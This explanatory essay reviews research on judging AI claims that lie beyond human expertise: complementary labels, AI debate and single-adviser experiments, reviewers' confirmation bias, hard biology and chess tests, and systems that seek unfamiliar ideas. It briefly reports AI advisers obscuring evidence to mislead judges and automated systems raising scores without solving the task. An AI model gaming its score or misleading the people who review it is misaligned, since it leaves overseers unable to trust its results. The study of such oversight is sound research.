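GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 92.7% of medical exam questions correctly, according to the full answer key. Estimates from 300 complementary labels also averaged 92.7%, with a typical error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for 300 full labels.

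In another medical test, a model sorted the abstracts of research papers by type of disease, with each type standing in for a specialist's field. Full labels gave an accuracy of 70.4% and complementary labels 68.8%. A weighted average of the two gave 69.7%, with a smaller typical error than either source alone. Combining the two kinds of labels may be the most practical use of the method, since specialists can often provide a few full labels.

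The financial test was harder. The model had to assign each Japanese company's financial report to one of 16 industries, which stood in for analysts' specialities. On the original 496 reports, full labels gave an estimated accuracy of about 19%, while complementary labels gave 11% with a typical error of 16 points, too imprecise to be useful. The researchers had used 15 complementary labels for every full one, but at 20% accuracy their formula requires about 71. With 3,269 reports, full labels gave 22% and complementary labels gave 27%, with a typical error of about 6 points for the complementary labels.

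Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide a program that searched for better designs of AI agents. On graduate-level science questions, mathematics problems and the medical abstracts, the designs it found beat handmade ones. The researchers tried guiding the search with either the corrected or the uncorrected scores and reported whichever worked better, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user could expect in advance.

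### When the right answer belongs to nobody

The method assumes that the right answer is among the options and that some specialist would recognise it. Both assumptions can fail when a claim is outside the available experts' knowledge.

Suppose a patient has a new disease that falls outside the fields of all four specialists. All four would correctly say no, so any of the four answers could be the rejected one. Whichever answer the system chose, it would avoid the rejected one three times in four, and the formula would estimate its accuracy as 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 0.25. The system's true accuracy on such questions is zero, because none of the four answers is right.

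The error is larger if the system may also answer "something else". A system that always gave this answer would never choose a rejected option, so *q* would be 1 and the formula would give 100% accuracy, whether or not the patients had new diseases. An AI system that claims to have found an unknown phenomenon is in effect answering "something else". The specialists' rejections are equally consistent with its claim and with an ordinary explanation that nobody on the panel knows.

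Specialists can also fail to recognise a case in their own field, particularly if it has unusual symptoms or overlaps with another field. Suppose that four specialists each wrongly reject one in five of the cases in their own field. Of 4,000 questions, about 1,000 would go to the right specialist, who would wrongly say no to 200. The other 3,000 would go to the wrong specialist, who would correctly say no. A system with 70% accuracy would choose the rejected answer in about 440 of these 3,200 cases, so *q* would be about 0.86 and the specialists' mistakes would lower the system's estimated accuracy to about 59%.

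The random choice of specialist matters too. Yin and colleagues warn against asking people to name the most plausible wrong answer. If a system with 70% accuracy always made the most plausible mistake, it would avoid the rejected answer only 70% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 10%.

Even when every assumption holds, the method measures average accuracy, but a reviewer usually has to judge a particular claim. In the example with four answers and 1,000 questions, specialists do not reject the system's answer on 900 questions, and it is right on 700 of those. A claim that one random specialist has failed to reject is therefore 78% likely to be true, up from 70% before the review.

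Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit open-ended problems, and that it breaks down when people can no longer give feedback and the right answer becomes unclear. They note that researchers have developed versions of it for biased or mistaken labels. Those versions could correct for specialists who make errors at a known rate, but nobody can measure that rate on questions without known answers.

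### Errors at the joins between fields

Specialists can each be right about their part of a claim while the whole claim is wrong. In the earlier example of dust, bacteria and rainfall, with invented numbers, the mineralogist confirms that the dust carries ten bacteria into each litre of cloud air. The microbiologist confirms that some bacteria make water freeze at −5 °C, when it would otherwise stay liquid. The cloud physicist confirms that ten particles per litre would increase rainfall if they caused freezing at that temperature.

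All three are right. But if only one bacterium in a thousand causes freezing, the cloud has one such particle in every hundred litres of air, a thousandth of the number the physicist was asked about. The argument assumes that the number of bacteria in one step equals the number of particles that cause freezing in another, and nobody was asked whether it does.

The parts can also be true under conditions that never occur together. For instance, the bacteria might survive only in warm air near the ground, while the physicist's calculation applies only to cold clouds several kilometres up. The number of pairs of fields that might not fit together also grows faster than the number of fields, from three pairs among three fields to fifteen among six.

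Complementary labels do not solve this problem. Yin and colleagues suggest using them to find software faults by asking each component's engineers to confirm that the fault is not in theirs. If the fault lay between two components, every engineer could truthfully say so. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another team's software expected newton-seconds. Each program could have passed a review of its own calculations. The right answer, a mismatch between the two programs, would have been missing from the options, as with the new disease.

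A panel can look for such errors by writing down what each part of the argument passes to the next, including the quantity, its units and the conditions under which it holds. The specialists who review adjoining parts then have to agree on the same statement. This is easier when they share a discipline, like the nine mathematicians who checked an AI system's proof about unit distances. It is hardest when their fields give the same familiar word different meanings.

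AI reviewers may help check how the parts of a paper fit together, where this is written down. In the study of 82 papers, 15 comments praised AI reviewers for spotting contradictions between sections. In one paper on simulating electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 noticed that the formula in the main text did not clearly match the algorithm, which none of the other reviewers had checked. But 37 comments complained that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it, sometimes in another section. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described how it had corrected for the bias. A reviewer that overlooks what one section says will have trouble checking whether it agrees with another.

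An error that nobody has written down is harder to find by reading. Measuring how many particles in the cloud cause freezing would expose the mistake about the bacteria, even if none of the three specialists had suspected it.

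## Experiments with judges working outside their knowledge

Unlike funding records, controlled experiments on oversight have answer keys, so in most of them the judge lacks the knowledge to assess the claim but someone else has it. Two recent studies, one in biology and one in chess, scored answers that the experts involved had failed to find.

### Hard science questions and a web browser

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields chose the correct answer from four options only 34% of the time, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. People who held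 or were studying for a PhD in the relevant subject scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

Someone guessing at random would score 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed, the non-specialists knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%, so searching did not make up for a lack of training on these questions.

AI models have since passed both groups. On the 198 hardest questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because they have so little room left to improve. Someone outside the field who accepted such a model's answers would do far better than the original participants did by searching.

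### Debates and single advisers

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

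In several of these experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The judges' ignorance was artificial, because anyone could have settled the question by reading the hidden text, but no such text exists for a claim outside all expertise.

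*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate could overcome the opinions people often hold on subjects they know little about. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims that specialists had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

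Judges accepted the single adviser's answer in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The ratio *h*/*f* from the earlier model of a reviewer is therefore about 1.3, so approval would raise a claim's chance of being true from 5% to less than 7%. After a debate, judges chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a ratio of 2.3, which would raise the same 5% chance to about 11%. Debate was clearly better, but a judge's approval was still weak evidence, even on questions that specialists had already settled.

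### The confirmation-bias study

An adviser that is wrong half the time is useful in experiments, but an AI system in normal use gives its own best answer and is usually right. The reviewer knows this and may accept whatever it says. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple ways of helping people in this position. The researchers told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time.

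In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and revised their estimates. They spent about seven minutes on a question. Half of them also began by reading two arguments from the model, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate. Some participants knew they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful to other AI systems.

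Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its first answer every time. Participants who read both arguments reached 73% and the others reached 69%, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. The bonus had no detectable effect. Reading both arguments did help when the model's first answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

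Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. This result and the overall accuracy imply that participants accepted the model's answer about 82% of the time when it was right and about 62% when it was wrong, again a ratio of about 1.3. Accepted answers were about 80% likely to be right, compared with 75% before review.

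The 72 conversations show how people caught the model's errors. In 40 of them, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the model told them, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a system whose false answers are consistent with one another.

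The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered the same subjects, except that surgery replaced general medicine. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list, generated by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

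One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed only in using *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". Its list of suggestions sensibly began with looking up both words, but specialists thought only about 40% of all the suggestions were likely to help someone outside the field.

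Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so neither group did better than the model. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list scored slightly lower, 72% against 74%. The researchers then changed the instructions and paid $15 for each right answer, and the difference disappeared. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who saw GPT-4's answers, perhaps because the answers led them to make similar choices, but ten people are too few to be sure.

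Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took evidence for any part of the answer as evidence for its conclusion. For instance, someone could confirm that the first four words of GPT-4's chosen translation mean "At the funeral, I" and feel reassured, even though both options begin with those words.

These participants could at least consult dictionaries and legal websites, and a determined researcher could find the errors. If a claim is outside everyone's knowledge, nobody can look up whether it is true. A reviewer could still confirm the familiar facts around it, but the experiment suggests that this might make them more confident without making them more accurate.

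The study also casts doubt on the success of a 2022 Anthropic experiment, based on the sandwiching idea, in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works only when people know things that the model does not, so it cannot help on a question where no person has relevant knowledge.

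The two experiments tested simple kinds of help, using models that are now old. Current models would be right more often, so judges would find it harder to improve on the models' answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a more elaborate method had helped human judges do better than they would by reading a modern model's own best answer.

### Debate with human judges in 2026

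Carro and colleagues published an experiment in October 2026 that had 507 participants and used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic airliners. Judges chose between two statements, read three short turns from each debater, then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably also be wrong about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

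Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct out of 92. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. About half the gain from debate may have come from doubt alone, because judges who lost faith in a false belief and started guessing would have reached 50%. The single-adviser group began near 50% and could not have gained in this way. The final debate score is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from just under 50% to nearly 70%. The results are better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it helps people recognise true ones.

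Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers put judges into groups and took a vote after the debate, weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. However, the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them, so some of the marking may be wrong.

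Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to follow their majority, and judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than judges with a wrong answer corrected it. This illustrates why agreement among copies of one model adds so little evidence.

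*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate as a way for AI judges to produce training signals. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper found that debate helps only when the debaters can classify answers better than the judge. An AI system might meet this condition for a claim that no person can judge, if it has worked out something that people have not. If the system is also guessing, its arguments will contain nothing that could lead the judge to the truth. A researcher could not tell these cases apart by watching the debate, because identifying the debaters' advantage requires knowing the correct answers.

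Most of these methods, including debate, divide a hard question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current versions depend on one person being able to give a clear and correct verdict on each small question, whereas in practice experts will disagree about some of them. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole. This may well be true of a claim that crosses fields, except for the links between its parts. A claim about a new phenomenon may have a central part that is as hard to judge as the whole claim. Bodkin and colleagues reported in October 2026 that no leading AI company had been documented using such oversight methods in production.

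### Biology questions that defeated the specialists

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test whose answers do not depend on what specialists know. Specialists wrote 99 questions about real biological data and based each answer on how the data were produced or on a separate measurement. One question asks which gene was disabled in a set of cells, which the experimenters know because they disabled it. Another asks which virus had infected a patient, which a laboratory test on the sample had already identified.

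Whoever wrote a question also had to show that the data contained a signal pointing to the answer. This is easier than finding the answer from scratch, so a question could be valid even if its writer could not have solved it. Up to five specialists then attempted each of the 99 questions. Of these, 76 were solved by at least one specialist and 23 by none. Anthropic had by then removed four other questions that turned out to be faulty.

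Anthropic's models could install software and download reference data, and each tried every question five times. On the 23 hardest questions, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, was right in 30% of its attempts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 23.5% of its attempts on those questions and 77.4% on the questions that specialists had solved.

Opus 4.6 was also less consistent on the harder questions. Among the questions it solved at least once, it succeeded in at least four of five attempts on 86% of those that specialists could solve, but on 44% of those that defeated the panel. It solved another 44% of the harder group only once or twice. Mythos Preview did this analysis at Anthropic's request, and the company's researchers thought it held up. The percentages for the harder questions imply that Opus 4.6 solved nine of the 23 at least once, four of them reliably, so one more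 or one fewer success would change the percentages considerably.

These questions fall between claims outside the judge's knowledge and claims outside everyone's, because no specialist on the panel could work out the answer but a record of it existed. The results show that a model can sometimes be right where a panel fails, and that researchers can measure how often. Such tests could give a machine the kind of track record that Goldman valued, without relying on an expert's opinion of any single answer. But they require someone to have set or measured the answer beforehand, as when researchers disable a gene, so they cannot cover a phenomenon that nobody has observed.

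A model's single answer to a question of this difficulty is more likely to be wrong than right. A biologist could easily check it by asking the model several more times, since answers that keep changing cannot all be right. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because a model can repeat the same mistake five times. Anthropic reports how often a right answer came up again, but a reviewer would need to know how often a repeated answer is right. Some of the questions that neither people nor models have solved may also have no recoverable answer, despite the precautions.

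### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The researchers in these experiments tried to help people judge with the knowledge they had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to give experts new knowledge. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. The researchers looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not use, and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them.

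They began with complicated positions, in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths preferred different moves. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and settles on one. Inside its neural network, each position becomes a long list of numbers, *z*. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with ones it had rejected, and looked for a list of weights, *v*, that distinguished them:

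minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ comes from the chosen continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ from a rejected one, and *v* · *z* multiplies each number in *z* by its weight and adds the results. ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small forces many of them to zero, so that *v* picks out something specific. The researchers were looking for a feature that was stronger in AlphaZero's preferred plans than in the alternatives. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

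Many of the results were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each concept, they first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and removed the concepts it failed to learn, which were 97.6% of the total. They then removed the 27.1% of remaining concepts that they could not reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

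The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, with no description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, and each improved by 6 to 42 percentage points. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

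In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The detour helped White because the pushed pawn weakened the defence around Black's king. In one continuation, White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, which would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster had missed the idea but could follow it after seeing the calculation, and called the bishop move clever.

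The gains may not all have come from learning the concepts. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison when they trained the earlier version of the program. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think experienced champions already do this. They describe the study as a proof of concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the machine. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is beyond dispute, but in a field where nobody knew whether the machine was right, the same training could teach experts to repeat its mistakes.

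*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that did not transfer. It involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because of a reply that AlphaZero had calculated it could answer. The researchers also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps out of habit.

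The comparison with human games suggests that no one already knew these concepts, and the best players in the world could begin to learn some of them. But Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, so the results are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They chose top players because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn such ideas from examples. A reviewer from outside the field would probably need more help.

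Teaching was also easier in chess because AlphaZero could supply many new puzzles and anyone could play out a line to see what happened. Chemists could study a machine's predictions in the same way to learn an unfamiliar idea about bonding, but someone might have to make a compound and measure its structure to get a trustworthy answer to each puzzle.

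## Systems that propose ideas researchers are unlikely to have

AlphaZero acquired ideas that grandmasters lacked as a by-product of learning to win. Other researchers have built systems specifically to find ideas that scientists are unlikely to have, a step towards the "alien science" that Anthropic warned about. If such a system succeeds, no group of experts is well placed to judge its ideas, so its makers need another way to tell the good ones from the bad.

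### Hypotheses that avoid the experts

The information scientist Donald Swanson noticed that papers on Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, linked it to thick blood, while papers in another field reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Few people read both, so nobody had suggested treating the disorder with fish oil. Later experiments supported the idea. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned Swanson's approach into a method that computers can apply to thousands of materials and drugs.

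One system uses a network built from published papers. Its points are researchers, materials (including drugs) and properties, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity or to treat a particular disease. Each paper links the researchers, materials and properties that appear in it. A program takes random walks through the network. It starts at a property, picks a paper that mentions it, picks an author or a material from that paper, moves to another paper with the same author or material, and so on. If walks from a property often arrive at a material, some researchers probably know about both, or work with people who do.

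Sourati and Evans first used the walks to predict what scientists would discover next. Given only the literature available in 2001, the program listed, for each of three electrical properties, the 50 materials most likely to have it. Its lists were right about twice as often as those of a model that learned from the text of the papers but ignored their authors. For COVID-19, 38% of the treatments it proposed entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text model. Drugs enter trials because scientists think they are worth testing, so the program was predicting scientists' choices and not necessarily the drugs' effects.

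To find ideas that scientists would miss, Sourati and Evans gave each combination of a material and a property two scores. The plausibility score measures how closely the two are related in published text, using a model that gives similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The distance score counts the steps between them in the network, passing through authors. A parameter, β, sets the balance between the scores and ranges from −1 to 1. At −1 the program picks the combinations most familiar to experts and at 1 the least familiar, ignoring plausibility in both cases. At 0 it considers only plausibility. Small positive values favour combinations that look plausible but few researchers are in a position to think of.

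β worked as intended. As it rose, scientists took longer to publish the predictions they eventually reached, both for the electrical properties and for about 70% of the diseases. During the study period, nobody reached any of the COVID-19 predictions made with β above 0.4. Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, likewise found that people discover such combinations years later, if at all.

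### Calculations in place of expert judgement

Most of the strangest predictions never appeared in a paper, so Sourati and Evans could not judge them from the publication record and used calculations instead. They scored materials that turn heat into electricity by their power factor, which depends on how much voltage a temperature difference produces and how well the material conducts electricity. They computed it with density functional theory, the approximation also used for GNoME's energies. For ferroelectric materials, which have an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse, they estimated the size of the polarisation from the crystal's symmetry. For diseases, they measured how close a drug lies to the cause of the disease on a map of which proteins interact. They had scores for about 45% of the properties.

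In an earlier version of the work, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) explain that they deliberately kept the calculations out of the ranking so that they could use them to test it. A system meant for practical use would also use the calculations to choose candidates. That would probably improve the list, but the calculations would no longer be an independent check on it.

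As β rose past zero, the chance that scientists would publish a prediction fell steeply, while the average calculated score held up until β was nearly 0.4. The best compromise for most properties lay between 0.2 and 0.3. In the cases Sourati and Evans examined, the average score of the predictions rose above that of scientists' published discoveries before falling. They attribute this to crowding, because researchers who keep working near past successes use up the best candidates there. They consider the test strict, since scientists could have calculated the same scores and followed them.

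Crowding may also weaken checks on familiar ideas. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists who share data, methods and collaborators trust one another's results more easily but confirm them less independently. A familiar idea therefore has many qualified reviewers, but they may all share a mistake.

The calculated scores are only predictions. A compound with a high power factor may be useless as a thermoelectric material because it also conducts heat too well, and a drug that lies close to a virus on the protein map may affect the infection without helping the patient. The calculations also rely on established theory. Researchers can use them to assess an unfamiliar pairing of a known compound with a known property, as they could with the chemists' rules, but the calculations would be as unreliable as those rules for a material in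 which the theory failed.

### Idea atoms from 16,068 papers

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, adapted this approach to research on large language models. Counting steps in a network did not work there, because machine learning researchers publish so widely that almost any two ideas lie within two steps of each other. The team instead trained models to estimate which ideas were within researchers' reach.

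The researchers collected 16,068 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarised each paper's methods as short statements, and a clustering program grouped statements that expressed the same idea. This produced 273 *idea atoms*, building blocks that recur across papers. The average paper contains 3.38 atoms, so they looked for new ideas among the 3,353,896 possible sets of three.

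The *coherence* score measures whether a set of atoms looks like something that could belong in one paper. Artiles and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each atom in a paper from those listed before it. For a set *S* of *n* atoms, the score is

*C*(*S*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(atom | atoms before it),

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to each atom. The score is high when every atom is one that the network would expect to find alongside the others.

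The *availability* score measures whether a research community is in a position to think of the set. For each of 39,791 authors, the researchers listed every atom in that author's papers, hid some of them, and trained two networks to match the hidden atoms to the right author. To score a new set, they find the authors who match it best and take the median of those match scores, because a single very prolific author might have worked on all three atoms without any wider group being near them. Unavailability, *U*, is this score with its sign reversed.

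The ranking combines the two:

*F* = (1 − β) × *z*(*C*) + β × *z*(*U*),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average candidate. Suppose β is 0.7, the value the researchers chose. A set that is one standard deviation above average in coherence and two in unavailability scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. A set that is three above average in coherence but only average in unavailability scores 0.9. The researchers kept the 300 highest-ranked sets, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote each one up as a short research proposal.

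The availability score has some predictive value, but its predictions about individuals are weak. Artiles and colleagues tested it on authors who first appeared in 2025. They picked three atoms that each author had used in separate papers but never together, and had the model match authors with combinations. It ranked a correct match above a wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For papers that such authors went on to write, the figure was about 55%.

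### What the human ratings could tell

Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees in computer science or machine learning each rated four proposals without knowing where they came from. One came from the sampler, and the others came from sets of atoms chosen by Claude, by Google's Gemini, and at random. The sampler and Claude tied on overall quality with an average of 4.03, ahead of the random sets at 3.75 and Gemini at 3.68. The sampler's proposals scored highest for novelty and feasibility, and Claude's for coherence and promise.

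With ten ratings each, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Random sets also did slightly better than Gemini's choices. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up all the proposals, including the random ones, and a capable writer can probably make any three ideas sound like they belong together, so the raters may have been judging the prose as much as the idea.

For larger comparisons, Artiles and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge. To test whether it could stand in for people, they recruited 50 participants with relevant degrees or expertise and had each compare one pair of research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the experts agreed only slightly more often than chance, and matching them is a low standard for an AI judge.

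The sampler's clearest advantage was variety, which can be measured without judging the quality of the ideas. By a standard measure of diversity, its 300 ideas amounted to about 225 distinct ones. Claude's amounted to about 57 when it chose each set in a separate conversation and 198 when it chose all 300 in one. Random choice scored even higher, at 250, so variety is useful only if the ideas are also good. Tiptree, which funded the work, sells research-discovery tools.

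### Checking ideas against later papers

A harder test was whether the method could anticipate later papers. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. They ranked the sets and checked how many of the top 10,000 were among the 2,424 sets that appeared in papers from 2025. A random 10,000 would contain about 21 of them.

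Ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 contained 762 of the sets, 35.9 times as many as expected by chance. In 733 of these cases, an earlier paper had already used the same three atoms together. The remaining 29 were among the 1,411 sets from 2025 that were strictly novel, meaning that no earlier paper in the collection had combined their atoms. About 12 of those would be expected by chance. Giving weight to unavailability, with β at 0.4, raised the number of novel sets found to 40, or 3.24 times chance, but it reduced the total to 453 and still missed 97% of the novel sets.

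*Judge Decoding*, one of the papers the system anticipated, received an oral presentation at a leading conference. It ranked 1,489th by coherence alone and first when β was 0.5 or 0.6. The example is encouraging, but the researchers could pick it out only after seeing what had been published.

The test can confirm only the ideas that people later reached. With β at 0.4, the list included 9,547 sets that no 2025 paper in the collection used. Some may be excellent and others senseless, but the test counts them all as misses. A system that did exactly what its makers want, finding good ideas that nobody else would have, would score zero. The list did score zero at β = 0.9, which could equally mean brilliant ideas or nonsense. The test is therefore best at showing that slightly unusual ideas are sensible, and it provides weaker evidence as β rises towards 0.7, the setting the researchers used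 to generate proposals.

Artiles and colleagues call the comparison an early proxy and say a better one would take years. Waiting longer would catch ideas that people reach slowly, but not those they never reach. The test also treats publication as success, although a published combination may turn out not to work.

Researchers may also have left a combination alone for a good reason. Some may have tried it, failed and published nothing, so the system would be recommending an idea that had already failed. Others may have avoided it because it was dangerous. Artiles and colleagues warn that in fields with harmful uses, a search for unavailable ideas could turn up the ones people had chosen not to pursue, and they apply their method only to literature where they consider this risk low.

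Both this method and that of Sourati and Evans can only rearrange concepts already in the literature. The unfamiliar ideas they produce therefore cross fields, and each part of such an idea has an expert. Neither method would suggest a phenomenon that nobody has described.

### Detectors that worked in simulation before anyone understood them

In some fields, a simulation can score a design that no one can explain. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time by comparing laser light sent along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to look for better layouts of lasers and mirrors (*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025).

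Urania works on a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can turn one layout into another by gradually adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers. Urania starts from thousands of mostly random settings, improves each one step by step, and then tends to start further rounds from the best results. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

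The score comes from Finesse, an established program for simulating such instruments. It calculates how strongly a design responds to a gravitational wave and how much noise it produces at 100 frequencies. Designs lose points for sending too much laser power through the optics. The physicists compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, after adjusting more than 50 of Voyager's settings for the same frequencies. A design that beat this improved Voyager must have had a better layout, and 50 did. For signals from neutron stars that have just merged, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that sees four times as far covers a much larger volume of space, so it might record such events nearly 70 times as often. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by the same group, puts the gain at about 50 times.

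Rana Adhikari, one of the physicists, told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). Adhikari would have called such a design ridiculous if a student had proposed it. To understand the best designs, the team set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflective and kept that setting if the sensitivity hardly changed. They also removed spaces that made no difference and replaced parts that carried little signal with equivalent lasers.

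Even then it took months to understand one design, which passes the light through an additional three-kilometre loop before detection. The team concluded that it probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. The published paper explains three of the 50 designs. They had to be simplified to be explained, which halved the sensitivity of the neutron-star design. Micah Hanks, editor of the news site The Debrief, wrote on publication that many of the program's tricks were still baffling. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, Krenn describes the human role as working out what the machine has done.

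The physicists could take the scores seriously before they understood the designs because the simulation uses well-tested laws of optics. But the scores cover only what the simulation includes. When the team tested fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced designs that would be useless in practice, with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. Some of Anthropic's automated researchers similarly raised their score without solving the problem.

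A more serious difficulty was that the main search left out the vibration that heat causes in mirror coatings. When the physicists calculated this noise for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities. They reran the optimisation with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres. Someone who did not already know that coatings matter could not have found the problem from the original scores. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other effects that the search leaves out, such as vibration in the mirrors' suspensions and the difficulty of keeping everything aligned, and accepts that including them may change which designs are best. Some of the beam splitters would also have to match their intended reflectivity to within about 0.1%.

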